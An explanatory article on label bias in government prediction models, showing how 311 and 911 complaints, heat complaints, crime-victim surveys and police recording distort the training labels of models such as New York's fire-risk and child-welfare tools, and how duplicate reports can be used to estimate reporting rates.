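# When public records measure reporting: label bias in government prediction models

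## How a complaint or emergency call becomes a training label

Many government agencies use statistical models to predict, for example, which buildings are likely to catch fire or which children are in danger. These models learn from past cases, which agencies usually take from their own files of complaints, emergency calls and hotline referrals. Those files leave out problems that nobody reported. If people in some places are less likely to report problems, the files systematically undercount problems there. This is label bias, and a model trained on such files may predict where people report problems rather than where problems occur.

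In much of North America, the files begin with a contact to 311 or 911. Residents of many cities use 311, the non-emergency number, to report problems such as noise or a broken street light, and can now also do so through an app or website. New York's service opened in 2003 and received 36.5 million contacts in 2025, of which 17 million were calls (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Visits NYC311 Call Center to Thank Staff*, 2026). Not all of these are complaints. When the mayor answered calls, one caller reported an abandoned vehicle and another wanted help with the recycling rules. Sacramento, a much smaller city, logged 521,178 service requests in its 2024/25 reporting year (Sacramento City Express, *City's 311 Customer Service Center sees growth, faster response times*, 2025).

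The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, counted 216.3 million voice calls in 2023 to 911, the emergency number in the United States and Canada. The total, published in the FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024), is missing three states. Call rates in such records can differ for reasons other than the number of emergencies. Alaska reported 0.22 calls per resident and New Mexico 1.89, nearly nine times as many. Part of that gap must come from how states and call centers count calls, and the FCC cautions that some of the returns are incomplete.

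### An apartment without heat

New York landlords must heat their buildings from October 1 to May 31. During the day, apartments must be at least 68°F whenever it is colder than 55°F outside. At night, the minimum is 62°F. Suppose a boiler fails one January evening and a bedroom cools to 57°F. This is the event the city wants to know about.

Someone has to notice a heating failure and decide to call. The city's housing agency, the Department of Housing Preservation and Development (HPD), asks tenants to try the landlord first, so a failure that the landlord fixes promptly may never reach 311. Other tenants don't call because they fear retaliation. *How NYC Closed Tens of Thousands of 'No Heat' Complaints*, from the news site City Limits, explains that this fear is reasonable because complaints are public and the landlord gets an automated call whenever a tenant in the building files one.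 When tenants don't call, real failures can go unrecorded. The records can also include false failures, since a tenant may complain about a bedroom that is 64°F at midnight, which is unpleasant but legal.

Next, an agent or an online form turns the complaint into a category and an address, with or without an apartment number. Details get lost. One dead radiator can be recorded as a building without heat. If the caller is anonymous, the inspector picks an apartment at random, according to HPD's *Heat and Hot Water*. That apartment may well have heat.

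HPD then groups the heat complaints from each property. It treats the earliest as the primary complaint and the rest as duplicates, and closes them all when it closes the primary. City Limits analyzed nine freezing days in January and February 2026, when the city received more than 30,000 heat and hot water complaints. HPD had marked 58 percent of them as duplicates, and it closed nearly 10,000 of these after phoning somebody in the building. At 155 Linden Boulevard in Brooklyn, it reached a tenant who had heat again but was not the one who had complained. Inspectors who came back after press coverage found a broken radiator in the complaining tenant's apartment and issued two violations. Repeated calls, on the other hand, inflate the count. Tenants at 707 East 242nd Street called more than 150 times in those nine days, but they are unlikely to have had 150 separate heating failures.

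A complaint does not always lead to an inspection. In the flowchart that HPD (2024) gives to community boards, staff first call the owner and call the tenant back, and an inspector "may inspect" only if the condition persists. The inspector can write a violation only if the temperature is below the legal minimum at that moment. Landlords know that a visit is coming, and tenant advocates told City Limits that some turn the heat on for the visit and off again afterwards. Of all the complaints from the cold spell, 1,381 led to a violation, which is under 5 percent. Inspectors could not get in for another 3,300. About 2,000 ended in an inspection without a violation, and in about 3,800 cases the tenant told the inspector that the problem was over. The low violation rate was not unusual, since the NYC Comptroller found that about 3 percent of heat complaints over seven years became violations.

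That 3 percent is not the share of complaints that were true. Cea Weaver, who directs the Mayor's Office to Protect Tenants, told City Limits that a phone call from HPD often gets the heat turned back on. In such cases the heat was out and the city dealt with it, but there is no violation on file.

Each complaint becomes a row in a database, and an analyst who wants to train a model on these rows must decide which column to predict. The label could be whether anyone complained or whether an inspector issued a violation. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg chose violations in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, where they trained a model to predict heat and hot water violations building by building. Because an official with a thermometer has checked them, violations exclude most false complaints, but they still miss most cold buildings where nobody complains. Heat inspections mostly follow complaints, so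 a building where nobody calls usually gets no inspection and no violation, and it looks like a well-heated building in the training data. Kontokosta and colleagues knew about this problem and compared their predicted violations with actual complaints to find out where people complain less than the state of their buildings would suggest.

### Notation

A little notation makes it easier to say what has gone wrong. Let $Y=1$ if the event happened in a given place and period, and $Y=0$ if it did not. Let $R=1$ if somebody reported it. Write $x$ for whatever the model knows about the place or person, such as the age of the building or the number of past complaints. Then

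$$p(x)=P(Y=1\mid x), \qquad r(x)=P(R=1\mid Y=1,\,x).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the event and $r(x)$ is the reporting rate, the probability that somebody reports the event given that it happened. The agency wants to know $p(x)$. If people never report events that did not happen, what it can observe is the product:

$$P(R=1\mid x)=p(x)\,r(x).$$

Suppose two buildings each lose heat on 10 percent of winter nights, but tenants report 80 percent of the failures in the first and 40 percent in the second. The city then receives reports on 8 percent of nights from the first building and 4 percent from the second. A model trained on these reports, even with unlimited data, will rate the first building as twice as risky. It will also pass a test on next winter's reports, because it predicts reports correctly. The analyst cannot fix this by studying the same reports more closely. A third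 building with a 5 percent failure rate and 80 percent reporting would also produce reports on 4 percent of nights, and the analyst could not tell from the reports that the second building fails twice as often.

People can sometimes report one event many times, as at East 242nd Street. The reporting rate is then the expected number of reports per day while the event lasts. On average, a five-day heat outage generates ten rows at two reports a day and one row at one report every five days. A plain count of complaints therefore combines how often the heat fails, how long it stays off and how readily the tenants call.

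The label is the recorded outcome that the analyst trains the model to predict. It may be $R$ itself, or something further along such as a violation. Either way it is a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity that stands in for the event because nobody observes the event directly. (Other authors use "proxy" differently. For Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, it means an input that gives away a person's sex or ethnicity. For Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, it means a clean side measurement, such as a sensor reading, that the errors in the main record do not affect.)

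The best-known case of a badly chosen proxy outcome comes from medicine rather than complaint records. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's costs as a measure of illness. Sick people do cost more, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, in part because Black patients had a harder time getting care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so checking its accuracy against cost data would not have revealed the problem.

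### Three problems that are easy to confuse

Every large database has mistakes in it, and people sometimes wave away label bias on the ground that the mistakes will average out. Some do. Suppose that tenants everywhere in the city report exactly half of all heating failures. Then $P(R=1\mid x)=0.5\,p(x)$. The model's probabilities are all half of what they should be, but the buildings are still in the right order. Now add some false reports, and let $f$ be the probability of a report when nothing happened. As long as $r$ and $f$ are the same everywhere,

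$$P(R=1\mid x)=f+(r-f)\,p(x),$$

which still rises with $p(x)$ provided that a real failure is likelier to produce a report than no failure. This is random label noise. An agency that only needs to rank buildings for inspection can live with it, given enough data. An agency that needs to know how many apartments are cold cannot, because its total will be wrong.

Label bias occurs when $r(x)$ varies with $x$, so that the errors depend on where the event happened or to whom. Vishnubhatla and colleagues make a similar distinction for American disaster statistics, in which the loss a county reports depends on both the damage and the county's capacity to collect data. They model the reported loss as the true loss plus a shift that occurs only in some places. Averaging over more counties with the same weakness in data collection does not reduce the shift.

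Ceccon and colleagues define label bias for a disadvantaged group as the share of its true positives that the data record as negatives, which is $1-r$ for the group in the notation above. In their tests, a positive is something good for the person, such as a loan. A heating report is similar because it can bring an inspector, and a tenant whose report is missing loses that chance. They took seven standard datasets, deliberately flipped labels in some runs and removed members of the disadvantaged group in others, and measured how unfairly the resulting models behaved. Removing people did less harm than they had expected from the literature. Label bias did more, especially when other inputs predicted group membership. Collecting more data on a neglected neighborhood, a common remedy for an unfair model, will therefore not help a city if the new rows have the same missing reports. Ceccon and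 colleagues could measure the harm because they left the labels in their test data unaltered, but a city with only 311 records has no test data free of the reporting bias.

Drug arrests raise a different problem because usually nobody calls 911 about a drug purchase. An officer has to go to a place, search someone and find drugs before there is a record. Ensign (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, separates reported incidents, which come from residents, from discovered incidents, which officers observe themselves after the system has sent them to a place. Police decide where to search, so heavily searched neighborhoods look worse in comparison with places where nobody searched, whereas missing reports make a neighborhood look better than it is. Ceccon and colleagues give arrests as an example of label bias because arrests concentrate in poorer neighborhoods and skew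 American crime data against Black people.

Records of offenses that police discover can also influence where police look next. Imagine a town whose north and south sides have the same amount of drug use, and whose police spend 60 of every 100 patrol hours in the north. If each patrol hour uncovers the same number of offenses on either side, 60 percent of the arrests will be in the north. A department that divides next year's hours in proportion to arrests will keep the 60–40 split indefinitely, and its records will seem to justify it. A department that sends every patrol to the side with more arrests will soon record no arrests in the south. Ensign et al. use a mathematical model of predictive policing to prove why this kind of feedback loop occurs. Reports from residents weaken the loop because they keep coming from places where no officer is looking, but in the model they cannot remove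 it unless the department also changes the data it feeds into the system.

Some records depend on both a resident's report and an official's finding. An official records a heat violation after a tenant's call prompts an inspection, so violation records leave out heating problems that tenants don't report as well as those that inspections miss.

### Who uses such models

Public bodies use predictions to decide whom to inspect, where to patrol, what to repair first and which families to look at more closely. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists child-welfare triage, benefit-fraud detection and the allocation of homeless services among the uses. It also cites an estimate that over 60 percent of Americans live where courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release people before trial.

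New York is unusually easy to study because a local law requires its agencies to declare their algorithmic tools every year. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools declared by nineteen agencies for 2025. HPD declared none, although City Limits reports that an algorithm in its inspectors' app picks their next stop from the outstanding complaints. The police declared three tools, none of which forecasts where to patrol, though departments in other cities have used crime prediction systems to do so.

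The Fire Department's model, called ALARM, scores the roughly 330,000 buildings on its inspection list from one (highest risk) to nine, and the department schedules inspections by the score. The model uses 311 complaints as an input and learns to predict structural fires from five years of the department's own incidents. This is much better than using complaints as the label, which would leave no way to check whether they are a good guide to fires. Because burning buildings rarely go unreported, training can compare complaints with actual fires and reduce the weight complaints get if they predict fires poorly.

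One of the models used by the Administration for Children's Services, which investigates child abuse and neglect in the city, estimates the chance that investigators will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The problem is harder here because an injured child counts as a positive case only if somebody reports the injury and an investigator then finds enough evidence. The agency uses the model's scores to choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for a quality review. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, which limits the harm a wrong score can do. A newer model, in use since February 2025, predicts whether a child whose family receives preventive services will be the subject of a substantiated investigation. Senior staff use it to decide which family conferences get a specialist. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania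 applies its screening tool earlier, when staff are deciding which hotline referrals to investigate.

The city's health department often learns of restaurant outbreaks through 311, but it acknowledges in its entry on the list that not everyone who falls ill reports it there. To find cases that 311 misses, the department worked with Columbia University to build a program that scans Yelp reviews for signs of food poisoning. Staff read the likely ones and ask the reviewers to get in touch. People who write restaurant reviews aren't a random sample of diners either, but they may be different people from those who call 311. The department has received no data for the program since January 31, 2025, and it cannot fix the fault without additional resources.

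## Why some events are reported and others are not

People usually report a problem only if they notice it, think it matters, know whom to tell, can get through, expect reporting to help and are not too afraid of the consequences. When there is no report, the records don't show which of these conditions was missing, so researchers have to ask people about events they didn't report. Because the US government has been asking crime victims since 1973, the evidence is much better for burglaries and assaults than for problems such as cold apartments.

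### Asking victims

The National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) covers crimes whether or not the police found out about them. Census Bureau interviewers return to each sampled address every six months for three and a half years. They ask everyone there aged 12 or over about crimes in the past six months, whether the police found out about each one, from the victim or anyone else, and if not, why not. The share that reached the police is a direct estimate of $r$, the reporting rate, that does not depend on police files.

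*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) puts that share at 48 percent for violent crime and 30 percent for property crime. The table gives its figures by offense for 2023 and 2024. The last three columns come from *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* (Wang and Thompson, 2025), which pools four years of interviews to get steadier numbers and groups victims by where they live.

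| Percent reported to police | 2023 | 2024 | Urban, 2020–23 | Suburban, 2020–23 | Rural, 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 44.7 | 47.9 | 38.4 | 42.5 | 51.0 |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46.0 | 23.6 | 13.5 | 29.1 | 52.4 |
| Robbery | 42.4 | 73.4 | 63.0 | 49.0 | 72.8 |
| Aggravated assault | 57.1 | 69.1 | 49.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Simple assault | 40.9 | 40.4 | 32.3 | 39.0 | 46.0 |
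| All property crime | 29.9 | 30.5 | 25.1 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Burglary or trespassing | 42.7 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4 | 75.0 | 72.7 | 76.5 | 81.4 |
| Other theft | 24.8 | 25.4 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 31.4 |

The figures for theft are more reliable than those for rape and robbery. Victims report about three in four car thefts and one in four other thefts in every column, but the rates for rape and robbery vary widely from year to year. Both changes from 2023 to 2024 are statistically significant by the usual test, but it is hard to believe that robbery victims became so much more willing to call the police in a single year while rape victims became so much less willing. The 2024 figures come from half the usual sample, because the other half answered a new questionnaire. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher thinks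 the smaller sample is the most likely reason the share of serious violence reported to police rose from about half to over 60 percent.

Reporting rates differ enough between places to distort a model's predictions. At the pooled rates, if a city district and a rural county had the same number of simple assaults, the police would hear of 1.4 times as many in the county as in the district.

The survey also has gaps. It leaves out murder victims, children under 12, people in prisons, hospitals and military bases, and crimes against businesses, such as shoplifting. Because sampling starts from addresses, it also misses people who sleep on the street. When a victim has suffered so many similar attacks that they can't tell them apart, the statisticians count at most ten. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, reports that about 49 percent of the people selected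 responded in 2024, and that the published confidence intervals don't account for any difference between those who respond and those who don't.

A victim who did not tell the police may not tell an interviewer either, particularly if the offender lives in the same home. In that case the survey misses unreported crimes more often than reported ones, and its reporting shares (the estimated percentages of crimes reported to police) are too high. The 2024 split sample is a rough test of this, because the Census Bureau randomly assigned households to the old or new questionnaire. According to *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026), the 2024 rate of violent victimization was 28.7 per 1,000 people with the new questionnaire and 23.3 with the old one. For rape and sexual assault the rates were 3.2 and 2.0, while for robbery, which victims report more often,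 both were 2.2. Asher (2026) observes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the gap was generally wider for crimes that often go unreported. Car theft is an exception, since most victims report it but the rates were 8.9 and 6.3 per 1,000 households. For violence, though, the old reporting shares are probably too high. Truman and Tapp's preliminary figures for 2025 do not include reporting shares, so those for 2024 are the latest.

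The survey also sometimes disagrees with police statistics on whether crime is rising or falling. From 2021 to 2022, its rate of serious violence rose by 75 percent while the police figures fell. The Council on Criminal Justice's *When Crime Statistics Diverge* describes how hard this made it to tell whether violence had gone up or down. The survey is the best available check on police records for these crimes, but it is also an imperfect measure.

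### From noticing to calling

People cannot tell an interviewer about things they failed to notice, so there is little direct evidence on how often events go unnoticed. Noticing matters because victims and witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports and officers at the scene only about 6 percent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024). For city problems, analysts can sometimes compare complaints with inspections. New York's health inspectors check every house in some neighborhoods for rats, whether or not anyone has complained. Martha Norrick, a city data official, told a public meeting that her office can compare their findings with 311 complaints, but that such opportunities are rare (transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *How accurate is 311 data in reflecting citywide issues?*).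 Even this comparison does not show whether the residents of a house with rats and no complaint never saw a rat or saw rats and did not report them.

There is more evidence that seriousness affects reporting, though the fullest figures are old. *Victimizations Not Reported to the Police, 2006-2010* (Langton, Berzofsky and colleagues, 2012) used five years of the same survey. It found that victims failed to report 59 percent of violent crimes that involved neither a weapon nor an injury, but only 31 percent of those that involved both. Among victims who did not report, 18 percent of victims of violence and 30 percent of victims of property crime said the matter was not important enough. Rape and sexual assault are a major exception to this pattern, since victims left 65 percent of them unreported, compared with 56 percent of simple assaults, which by definition involve no weapon or serious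 injury. A city that ranks neighborhoods by police reports will therefore undercount rape and sexual assault more than some less serious crimes.

People also need to know where to take a problem, and many take it somewhere other than the police. Langton and colleagues found that the most common reason victims of violence gave for not reporting to the police was that they had dealt with it in another way (34 percent), such as by telling a manager or a school official. At school, 76 percent of violent crimes were not reported to the police. Some of those victims did tell the school, which may well have a record, but that record won't be in a police dataset.

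People who contact 311 may struggle to find the right category for their complaint. In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, Donnelly (2026) describes trying to report a sewer backup in his building after midnight. New York's 311 app directed him to a new AI search, which failed to find the right complaint type when he typed "sewer backup". This is one man's experience, but a journalist is more persistent than most, and someone with less patience might have given up without filing a report.

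Kontokosta and colleagues used records to compare the neighborhoods of buildings where their model predicted a heating violation but nobody complained with those of buildings where tenants complained but the model predicted no violation. The buildings without complaints were in areas with more residents who speak limited English. That is consistent with language being an obstacle, but these areas also had lower rents, lower incomes and higher unemployment, and the comparison is between neighborhoods, not individual tenants. The researchers suspected that internet access matters too, but did not measure it. They did not measure free time either, and a tenant with two jobs may not have time to wait on hold.

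Some people don't call the police because they expect nothing to happen. Among victims of violence who did not report the crime, the share who said the police would not or could not help was 10 percent in 1994, 7 percent in 2005 and 20 percent in 2010. For property crime, this was the most common reason, at 36 percent over 2006–2010. In New York City, the criminologist Min Xie found that reporting of violent crime fell from 49 percent in the late 1990s to 35 percent in the early 2020s, and reporting of property crime fell from 31 to 21 percent. Vital City's *Crime Victims Can Help Point the Way Forward* reports that over the same period, the share of victims of violence who said they didn't report because the police wouldn't help rose from 7 to 16 percent. If those percentages refer to victims who didn't report, a rough calculation suggests that this belief could account for about half of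 the 14-point fall in the reporting of violence.

Norrick mentions a related reason, which is simple fatigue. Nobody is going to call 311 about every rat in New York.

Fear matters most in some of the worst cases. Among victims of partner violence who did not report it, 38 percent told interviewers that they feared reprisal or did not want to get the offender into trouble. Among victims who did not report an attack in which the offender had a weapon and injured them, 42 percent gave this reason. Women gave it more often than men (20 percent against 8). These are survey answers, and the category combines people who fear the offender with people who want to protect him. City Limits described tenants' fear of retaliation by landlords, but it relied on interviews and did not measure an effect.

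Elisa Jácome used a change in immigration enforcement as a natural experiment. She studied Dallas police records around 2015, when the federal government narrowed its deportation priorities to people convicted of serious crimes, and found that Hispanic residents reported more crime after the change. Survey data are harder to interpret. In the 2024 interviews, noncitizens described 13.4 violent victimizations per 1,000 people, compared with 24.0 for citizens. Noncitizens may be safer, but those who worry about deportation may also be reluctant to describe a crime to a federal interviewer.

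### Does trust change calling? The Milwaukee dispute

Surveys suggest that people who distrust the police don't necessarily call them less, perhaps because they have nobody else to call. Black Americans on average trust the police less than white Americans do, yet in 2006–2010 Black victims left 46 percent of violent crimes unreported, compared with 54 percent for white victims. In an earlier survey by Bobo and Thompson, 93 percent of Black respondents and 90 percent of white respondents said they would call the police about a burglary, although only 35 percent of Black respondents expected the police to take them seriously, compared with 60 percent of white respondents.

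A better test is whether reporting changes when trust in the police suddenly falls. In October 2004, off-duty Milwaukee police officers beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, outside a party, and an on-duty officer who arrived joined in. The public learned of it on February 6, 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* put a photograph of his swollen face on its front page. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk's *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (2016) used the city's 911 records to examine whether residents then stopped calling.

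They counted crime-related calls in each of 596 small neighborhoods, week by week, from March 2004 to December 2005. The average neighborhood had about three a week. The design is an interrupted time series: fit the trend before the story, extend it, and see how far the later calls depart from it. In simplified form, the model for the expected number of calls $C_{it}$ from neighborhood $i$ in week $t$ is

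$$\log E[C_{it}] = a_i + m_t + b\,t + D_t\left(\delta + \gamma_1 s_t + \gamma_2 s_t^2\right) + \text{controls}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the neighborhood's usual level, $m_t$ the effect of the calendar month and $b$ the trend before the story. $D_t$ is 0 before the story and 1 after it, and $s_t$ is the number of weeks since the story. The part in parentheses is the effect of the story, which may start with a jump and then fade or grow along a curve. The controls include the crimes police recorded that week, to account for drops in calls caused by drops in crime. This control is imperfect because many recorded crimes begin as calls.

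Desmond and colleagues estimated that Milwaukee lost about 22,200 calls, more than half of them from Black neighborhoods, and that the effect lasted over a year. That would be about a sixth of the roughly 130,000 crime-related calls the city had in a typical year. The researchers also reported that other cases of police violence against unarmed Black men, local and national, had affected crime reporting in the city.

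Michael Zoorob reran the same analysis in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020) and found that the final week of data, week 47 after the story, was an extreme outlier. Without that week, the effect was no longer statistically significant, either for all calls or for calls about violence. One week can matter this much because of the squared term, $s_t^2$, which is above 2,200 by week 47. The end of the series therefore strongly influences the shape of the whole curve, including the supposed jump at the start. Zoorob also tried methods that use only the weeks near the story and found no decline.

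Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, agreed that the outlier deserved scrutiny and that the raw number of calls did not appear to fall after the story. They attributed this to the weather, because the story came out in February and calls normally rise between winter and summer. If calls rise less than usual, a simple before-and-after comparison can show no drop even though some people have stopped calling. They still concluded that calls from Black neighborhoods had declined.

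The seasonal point is correct, but these data can do little to adjust for season. The study window contains each month from March to December only once before the story and once after it, so an unusually cool spring or a quiet summer in 2005 would look much like a loss of trust. Zoorob has the stronger argument about the original estimate, because a finding about a whole city's behavior over a year should hold up when one week is removed. Some people in Milwaukee may still have stopped calling, but an analyst should not use the figure of 22,200 to correct anything.

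Studies of more cities have not settled whether police violence reduces calls to the police. *Police Legitimacy and Citizen Coproduction* (2020) examined 25 well-publicized cases of police brutality in 22 American cities, comparing changes in calls where the incidents happened with changes elsewhere, and found little evidence that calls fell. According to Brown University's *The Ripple Effects of Police Violence on Community Reporting*, a later study found that 911 calls fell in 13 large cities in the months after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, while sensors detected more gunshots. A fall in crime would not easily explain that pattern. The magazine City Journal objects that the researchers may have picked up a decline in policing instead of a decline in trust. That distinction matters less for training a model on the calls than for learning what people think of the police,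 since under either explanation a given number of calls no longer represented the same amount of gunfire.

### Too many reports

Besides missing some problems, records can contain too many reports of the same thing, or reports of things that are not really problems. In *1,058 Philadelphia Addresses Have Called 311 More Than Twenty Times*, Nick Jain (2026) grouped by address all 553,308 requests that Philadelphia published for January 2024 to June 2026. The 1,058 addresses with more than twenty requests are half a percent of the 227,981 addresses in the records but account for 6 percent of the requests.

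The details don't support attributing these reports to 1,058 habitual complainers. One of the addresses, a large rental complex, had 112 maintenance complaints, 66 of which were still open. One tenant may have filed them all, or 112 tenants may have filed one each; the public data don't identify callers. Another address had 87 reports of illegal dumping in 709 days, and the city closed every one. Those could be 87 loads of trash or a few loads reported many times. The difference matters for a model that predicts dumping, but both histories produce the same count.

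Jain also argues that chronic complaining is not a feature of poor neighborhoods, citing 6,868 combinations of address and problem that each drew at least twenty requests. That count cannot be right as stated, because so many combinations would have drawn at least 137,000 requests, a quarter of the total, and all the addresses with twenty or more requests account for only 6 percent. The claim may still be true, but these numbers don't support it.

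In "Contested Boundaries" (2016), Joscha Legewie and Merlin Schaeffer combined 4.7 million of New York's 311 requests with census data to study complaints about neighbors who made noise, drank in public or blocked a driveway. They used edge-detection algorithms, which normally find the outlines of objects in photographs, to locate where the city's ethnic makeup changes. Complaints were more frequent where one group's area blurred gradually into another's than at sharp borders. Their explanation is that people come into conflict where it is unclear whose neighborhood it is. If so, some noise complaints measure tension between neighbors, and parties in the blurred zones may be no louder than parties elsewhere.

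Complaints made out of spite are harder to clean up than duplicates. A city can merge ten calls about one pothole, but a spiteful complaint may still be true. Sincere complaints can also be wrong. Donnelly's neighbors called the fire department because they smelled what they reasonably took for a gas leak, but the smell came from the sewer. When Kontokosta and colleagues found buildings with heat complaints but no predicted violation, they did not conclude that the tenants had made things up, since the model might, for example, have missed a real fault.

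### What gets written down

A report still has to become a record. Let $w(x)$ be the probability that an agency records an event as what it was, given that somebody reported it. Leaving false reports aside, the share of cases with a positive label is then

$$p(x)\,r(x)\,w(x).$$

Victimization surveys estimate $r$ because interviewers ask whether the police found out about a crime, not whether they filed it correctly. In one district, victims might report 80 percent of assaults and officers record half of those reports. In another, victims might report half and officers record 80 percent. The database would contain 40 percent of assaults in both districts, but a campaign to encourage reporting would do much more good in the second.

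Wu and Frias-Martinez explain that police may decline to record an incident because the evidence is weak or because of their own biases. They cite Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class. Racially mixed communities there were less willing to complain at all. But their crime model combines reporting and recording into a single rate, because local police forces almost never provide the information needed to separate the two.

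Auditors with access to the original calls can distinguish crimes that nobody reported from crimes that police failed to record. In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales compared what people had told the police with what officers recorded. It estimated that forces failed to record 19 percent of reported crimes, including 33 percent of violent offenses and 26 percent of sexual offenses. American police may do better or worse. If they failed to record violent crimes at the same rate, their records would include 32 percent of violent crimes, compared with the 48 percent that victims report.

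Smaller choices in how a 311 system records requests also affect the data. When a caller in Philadelphia gives a street corner as the location, the system files the request at the intersection. One corner in Chestnut Hill has 76 reports of street defects, drawn from the surrounding blocks, so a model would overestimate the defects at that corner. Each new call also gets its own case number, and Jain says that whoever answers the 112th call from an address cannot see the previous 111. The city can also close a request without fixing the problem. It gives a reason for fewer than 15 percent of closed requests. Among 285 requests from chronic addresses that did have an explanation, the most common was that the city had referred the matter to another organization (81), just ahead of "Issue Resolved" (79).

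Agencies also change their forms and definitions. In 2013 the FBI replaced a definition of rape that covered only the forcible rape of women with one that covers victims of either sex and does not require force. Police departments that adopted it counted more rapes even though no more had taken place. A new app can also raise or lower the number of reports. If New York's AI search sends people with sewer backups to the wrong category, or to none, sewer complaints will fall even though the sewers haven't improved. A model trained on data from before and after the change would treat the drop as an improvement in the sewers, so an analyst who sees a sudden jump or drop should check when the agency last changed its form.

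## Estimating how often events go unreported

Researchers who study fallen branches or broken boilers rarely have anything like the National Crime Victimization Survey. They have to estimate the reporting rate from the reports themselves or go out and look for problems.

### The identification problem

In two imaginary neighborhoods, Elm Park and Mill Hill, every fallen tree limb lies on the sidewalk for ten days, until a crew clears it on its regular round. A limb draws an average of 0.3 reports a day in Elm Park and 0.05 in Mill Hill. If reports arrive independently, the chance that somebody reports a limb before the crew arrives is $1-e^{-0.3\times 10}$, or 95 percent, in Elm Park and $1-e^{-0.05\times 10}$, or 39 percent, in Mill Hill. If 105 limbs fall in Elm Park over a year and 254 fall in Mill Hill, the city receives reports of roughly 100 limbs in each neighborhood.

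An official who counts reported limbs will conclude that the neighborhoods have the same problem, and ten more years of counts will not change that. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove the general result. If $\Lambda$ events happen in a year, each lasts $T$ days and people report each one at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, the expected number of events reported at least once is

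$$\Lambda\left(1-e^{-\lambda T}\right).$$

This is again the product $p(x)\,r(x)$, with $\Lambda$ in place of $p$ and the factor in parentheses in place of $r$. A low count can result from few events or from little reporting, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

Researchers have often dealt with this by assuming that one of the two factors is the same everywhere. O'Brien, in *Urban Informatics*, describes both versions of this assumption for Boston's 311 requests. To use the requests as a measure of decay, a researcher must assume that reports match real conditions, while using them to measure how much residents look after public space means assuming that conditions are equally bad all over the city. At least one of these assumptions must be wrong, and quite possibly both are.

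### Positive-unlabeled data

Complaint records are positive-unlabeled data, in which some cases are confirmed events and the rest may or may not be events. A building with a heating complaint is a positive, assuming nobody complains when the heat is working. A building without a complaint is unlabeled, because the heat may be working or the tenants may not have reported that it is out, but an ordinary classifier treats every such building as heated.

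To do better, an analyst has to assume something about which events get reported. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual assumptions. The more common one is "selected completely at random", under which every event has the same chance $c$ of getting a label. Then $P(R=1\mid x)=c\,p(x)$, as in the earlier example of a city where tenants everywhere report half of all heating failures, and the analyst needs only $c$ to turn a model's scores into probabilities that the event occurred. A modest random inspection could supply $c$. For complaints, however, this assumption rules out the bias the analyst is trying to measure, because a constant $c$ means that no neighborhood under-reports more than any other.

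Under the weaker assumption, "selected at random", the chance that an event is labeled may depend on traits the analyst can observe, such as building size or the languages spoken nearby, but it is the same for any two events that share those traits. This is more believable, though it still fails if tenants stay quiet because of something missing from the data, such as a landlord's threats. It also leaves both $p(x)$ and $r(x)$ unknown, so it does not solve the identification problem by itself. Liu and colleagues solve it by using information that most analysts discard, and Boxer and colleagues solve it by adding another assumption.

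### Counting duplicate reports

Cities usually merge repeated reports of the same pothole or fallen limb and count it once. In the imaginary neighborhoods, Elm Park's 100 reported limbs would draw about 315 reports in all, and Mill Hill's 100 would draw about 127. Merging the duplicates would reduce both totals to 100 and hide the evidence that people in Mill Hill report more slowly.

Liu and colleagues turn this into an estimate. They assume that reports of an event follow a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently and at a constant average rate $\lambda$ for as long as the event lasts. The average wait for the first report is then $1/\lambda$ days. Nobody observes that wait, because nobody knows when the limb fell. But a Poisson process has no memory, so the wait from the first report to the second has the same average, and the city does record that. The first report shows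 that the event exists, and the analyst starts the clock there and counts only what comes afterwards:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\text{duplicate reports}}{\text{days observed after the first report}}.$$

Suppose inspectors reach three fallen limbs 5, 10 and 15 days after the first report of each, and by then the limbs have received zero, one and two duplicate reports. That is 3 duplicates in 30 days, or 0.1 a day, which implies that such a limb goes unreported for an average of 10 days after it falls. In Elm Park the analyst would find about 215 duplicates in 717 days, and in Mill Hill about 27 in 541 days. Dividing duplicates by days recovers the true reporting rates of 0.3 and 0.05 a day.

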